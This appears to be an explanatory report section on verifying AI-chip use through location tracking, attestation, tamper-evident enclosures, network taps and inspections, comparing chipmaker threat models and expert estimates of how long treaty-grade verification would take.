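The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine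 asked it to confirm what Foster said.

Foster has an interest in the bill, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia's conduct supports it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool with which customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The tool dates from 2025 and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The announcement came the day before three days of congressional hearings began. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the announcement as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

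The association's objection looks weak if "infeasible" means that nobody can verify where a GPU is. It is stronger against a demand to track every exported chip even when the owner wants to hide it, because customers who run Fleet Intelligence are cooperating. Nvidia has not accepted a kill switch, but it has made a tool compulsory for some customers, which is hard to reconcile with Reber's defence of software that the customer can choose to use.

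Congress was close to passing the Act in early December 2026, as part of the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the defence bill along with two other export-control bills. Negotiators had not yet released the final text. Faisal describes the measure as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that a company could comply without changing its chips. China's government had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

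Even perfect location checks would miss a Chinese company that rents chips in, say, Malaysia and uses them over the internet, because the chips would be where the exporter said they would be. Pinging a chip doesn't identify its user, but cloud companies can check who their customers are. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two bills accompanying the Chip Security Act, addresses this kind of remote access, as do the Commerce Department's new rules, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide.

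## Does the evidence hold when the chip's owner is the one being checked?

Evidence from today's chips is not reliable on its own when the chips' owner is the one being checked. Chipmakers developed attestation for AI chips to protect a customer from the company that runs the server. When a regulator or a rival country wants to check how someone trains AI, the party being checked owns the chips, keeps them for years and may be a government with its own semiconductor laboratories. Researchers have suggested inspections, stronger enclosures and separate monitoring devices, but these need years of engineering, the consent of the party being checked, or both.

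### What the chipmakers promise

In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for Nvidia's system, an attacker may control the server's operating system, intercept traffic between the CPU and the GPU, and even unplug the GPU. The model excludes attackers who open the chip's package to probe the wiring or memory inside, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That risk is a weaker deterrent for an owner with 10,000 GPUs, who can afford to ruin a few, than for a rogue technician at a cloud company, who would have to explain a dead one.

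The vendors differ in which physical attacks they try to stop. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia aims to stop "basic physical attacks", such as eavesdropping on the connections between chips, but not "sophisticated" ones. Intel and AMD exclude some attacks that Nvidia aims to stop. Nvidia's protection depends on an Intel or AMD processor, so the whole system is designed to resist only the attacks that both Nvidia and the processor's vendor aim to stop.

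None of this guarantees that the chip will keep running, because whoever controls the server can switch it off. For the hospital, that is an interruption, but a developer under investigation could switch it off to avoid producing evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming that a party that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

Brundage and colleagues expected in 2020 that defeating an enclave would take "relatively extreme measures". In October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a current Intel or AMD server can extract cryptographic keys from its TEE with equipment costing under $1,000. They also showed that stolen attestation keys undermine GPU attestation. Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type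 remain out of scope, and AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), gave the same reason for planning no fix. However, AMD did patch another flaw that required physical access, even though *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says that flaw was also outside the threat model.

The 2020 remark is wrong when the attacker owns the chip, though it may still be fair for an attacker who can reach the server only over a network. The equipment costs about $1,000, while a single H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023. Once an owner might have attestation keys, a valid signature no longer proves that a protected chip produced it.

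The risk from a cheating owner depends partly on who the owner is. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) expects commercial firms to attack mostly through software, which signed firmware can largely prevent, and better-funded groups to attack the hardware physically. But since a physical attack can cost under $1,000, a firm could afford one too. States can open and alter individual chips in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be impractical, so Ansari worries more about a state sabotaging the chip's design or the factory.

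### Trusting the maker

Brundage and colleagues welcomed open enclave designs because outsiders could examine them. Nvidia has published the source code of some drivers and of its attestation tools, but Gu and colleagues found that most of the system remains closed. They could not establish which of two security processors on the GPU produces the attestation report, because Nvidia named one in a talk and the other in its patents. They don't think the answer affects security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip, but a foreign inspector would still want to know it.

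Few outsiders get to test such systems thoroughly. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products, and Nvidia said at the time that it offered no bounties for reported flaws. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Diligent searching can account for part of a high count, so the count doesn't show that Intel's and AMD's technologies are less secure than Nvidia's.

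An open design would not remove all suspicion. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards. The paper proposes that rival countries design the critical parts together and justify every choice to each other.

The root of trust makes the same problem worse. Nvidia certifies the secret key in each GPU, signs the firmware and can revoke certificates. A hospital can accept relying on Nvidia, but China would have to rely on an American company for evidence about American data centres, and the United States would have the same difficulty with Huawei's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors beside each AI chip, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. Both blocs would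 still have to trust the enclosure around the processors, which might mean putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

Even a design that everyone trusts leaves the question of whether the factory followed it. Inspectors can remove a chip's layers one at a time (there may be 100), scan each with an electron microscope and compare the circuits with the design. This destroys the chip, so they can do it only to a sample. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in a thousand. If a saboteur has altered $n$ chips, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

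$$1 - 0.999^{n}.$$

The chance of sampling at least one altered chip is about 10% if 100 are altered, 63% if 1,000 are and 99% if 5,000 are, and the alteration must then be visible under the microscope. Sampling therefore works best against large-scale cheating, such as a secret training run on thousands of chips. It offers little protection against model theft, because one compromised chip may be enough. Aarne and Petrie would also assign chips to buyers at random, so that a saboteur could not easily send an altered batch to a particular data centre.

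### Seals and inspections

Inspectors may be able to tolerate an owner who can break into a chip if the chip is tamper-evident, meaning that a break-in leaves marks. Ansari compares this approach with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but cannot shut them down remotely.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a companion to the paper on international security, argues that tamper-evident hardware is enough to verify what chips have done. An owner might open one enclosure undetected, but not thousands. Inspectors would need a register of who holds which chips, and would visit sites at random to look for damage. Chips could also log every period without power, which the owner would have to explain, and tamper-resistant cameras could monitor the racks between visits.

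All of this requires inspectors to know that a site exists and to have access to it, even if a military or intelligence agency uses AI there. A seal deters only an owner who minds being caught, so a country that has decided to leave an agreement can break the seals and start training.

### Enclosures that disable the chip

The tamper-proof enclosure in the full flexHEG design is meant to stop a country that owns the chips from removing the guarantee processor and keeping a working AI chip. An attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys and permanently disable the chip, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne consider this necessary for any promise about future use. They also require false alarms to be rare, since a clumsy repair could otherwise destroy a very expensive chip.

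The main drawback is how long it would take. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, before companies filled many new data centres with ordinary chips. For a version built into the chip or its circuit board, they estimated 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years until older chips were no longer useful for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts. Fitting devices to existing chips would be faster, but those devices might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

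Ansari reports that, as of April 2026, nobody had fabricated flexHEG or Petrie's embedded off-switches, or tested either against physical attacks. The 2027 target now looks very hard to meet. Ansari also doubts that fewer than 40,000 transistors are enough for each off-switch block, because the circuitry that protects smartcards against physical attacks takes up a lot of space. If he is right, the estimate of 0.5% extra transistors is too low.

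Some smaller pieces exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power use from outside. The UK AI Security Institute used existing confidential computing to run AI safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined. The developer took part willingly, so the pilot did not test whether the evidence would hold up against an owner trying to fake it.

Aarne and Petrie do not expect early enclosures to be perfectly tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access, so they would still send inspectors to check a random selection of them.

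### Checking from outside the chip

Baker and colleagues would rather not depend on any one kind of evidence. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others:

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records signed by the chips | Flawed or sabotaged chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The most revealing links are the hardest to tap |
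| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | A small, loyal group may stay silent |
| Interviews | Staff who contradict each other or the records | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

They consider the security features in AI chips potentially the most precise of these, but also the hardest to secure. The same chip has to run the computation and produce the evidence about it, and its maker has commercial reasons to put speed and release dates first. If a serious hardware flaw turns up after manufacture, replacing the chips may be the only fix. At 2023 prices, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. A separate monitoring device can be much simpler, and both sides can examine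 its design and oversee its production.

It is hard to infer what a chip did from outside it. Tapping individual chips would mean modifying proprietary connections that carry terabytes a second. Connections between servers are easier to reach but reveal less. They still carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough for a single tap to fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so inspectors would have to record random samples. Sensors are simpler, but an owner could hide a modest amount of computing within their margin of error.

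The layers can also interfere with each other. A tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the owner shares the key, and Nvidia has been encrypting more of the links between its GPUs. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing keys only to chips that the owner supervises, or turning confidential computing off during ordinary work. Turning it off would remove the protection against theft that the 2020 report called for.

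The layers of verification that rely on people need the least new technology. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 people for Gemini, so a large violation could involve many potential witnesses, including people who helped tamper with the hardware. But a government could use a small group of carefully vetted staff, and Baker and colleagues warn that automating AI research would leave fewer people who know about a violation.

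They found a plausible answer to every way they identified of getting around the checks, but they expect that owners could still defeat the technical layers until much more research is done. All the layers except intelligence agencies also depend on the owner's cooperation, either to install devices or to let staff speak to inspectors.

### How long it would take

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He found that many of those most useful for an international treaty are among the least mature. The six that he puts at the core of treaty verification are:

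| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Deployable now |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Partly deployable now, with a fuller system feasible soon |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research and development |
| Claims verified by flexHEG | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches in the hardware | Needs research and development |

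So a treaty could build on existing work, since two of the six are at least partly ready. The ratings are one author's judgement of published work. Ansari wrote that GPU confidential computing did not yet support several GPUs together, but Nvidia had already introduced modes for eight.

For on-chip mechanisms, he cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that development would take 18 months to 4 years and wide deployment another 4 years. Counting from April 2026, wide deployment would be reached between late 2031 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne give a similar range of 3.7 to 7.9 years, but Aarne worked on both estimates, so they are not independent.

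The delay matters because governments can impose new features fairly easily only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari thinks this leverage could fade by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, again including Brundage, gives a more hopeful assessment. It concludes that countries cannot yet verify compliance with rules about computing in each other's data centres, but probably could within a few years with a serious effort. Devices outside the chip might take only several months to design, build and deploy.

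The two assessments differ mainly because they concern different routes. Harack and colleagues agree that new mechanisms on AI chips would take years, and they see no obvious solution to some of the obstacles. Their plan avoids them:

1. The developer's existing chips, or special network devices, record short cryptographic fingerprints of the code and data in use.
2. The countries jointly build and guard a neutral data centre.
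3. The developer later supplies the actual code and data to that centre, which checks them against the fingerprints.
4. The centre runs the other side's tests, and only the results come out.

Making the network devices would not require the most advanced factories, so both sides could produce or check them more easily. Using existing chips would be quicker still, but attestation keys that an owner can extract for under $1,000 would be useless on their own. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that both sides inspect all the relevant hardware and then monitor it continuously to rule out physical attacks. They also state that their forecast depends on political will. Ansari lists countries' objections to foreign control over their chips as one of the obstacles.

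The estimate of several months seems plausible for simple devices such as power meters. It seems too short for the work Baker and colleagues describe for network taps, which includes solving problems in data analysis and possibly making and installing millions of units. Harack and colleagues themselves say the cost and timing of their network scheme remain open questions.
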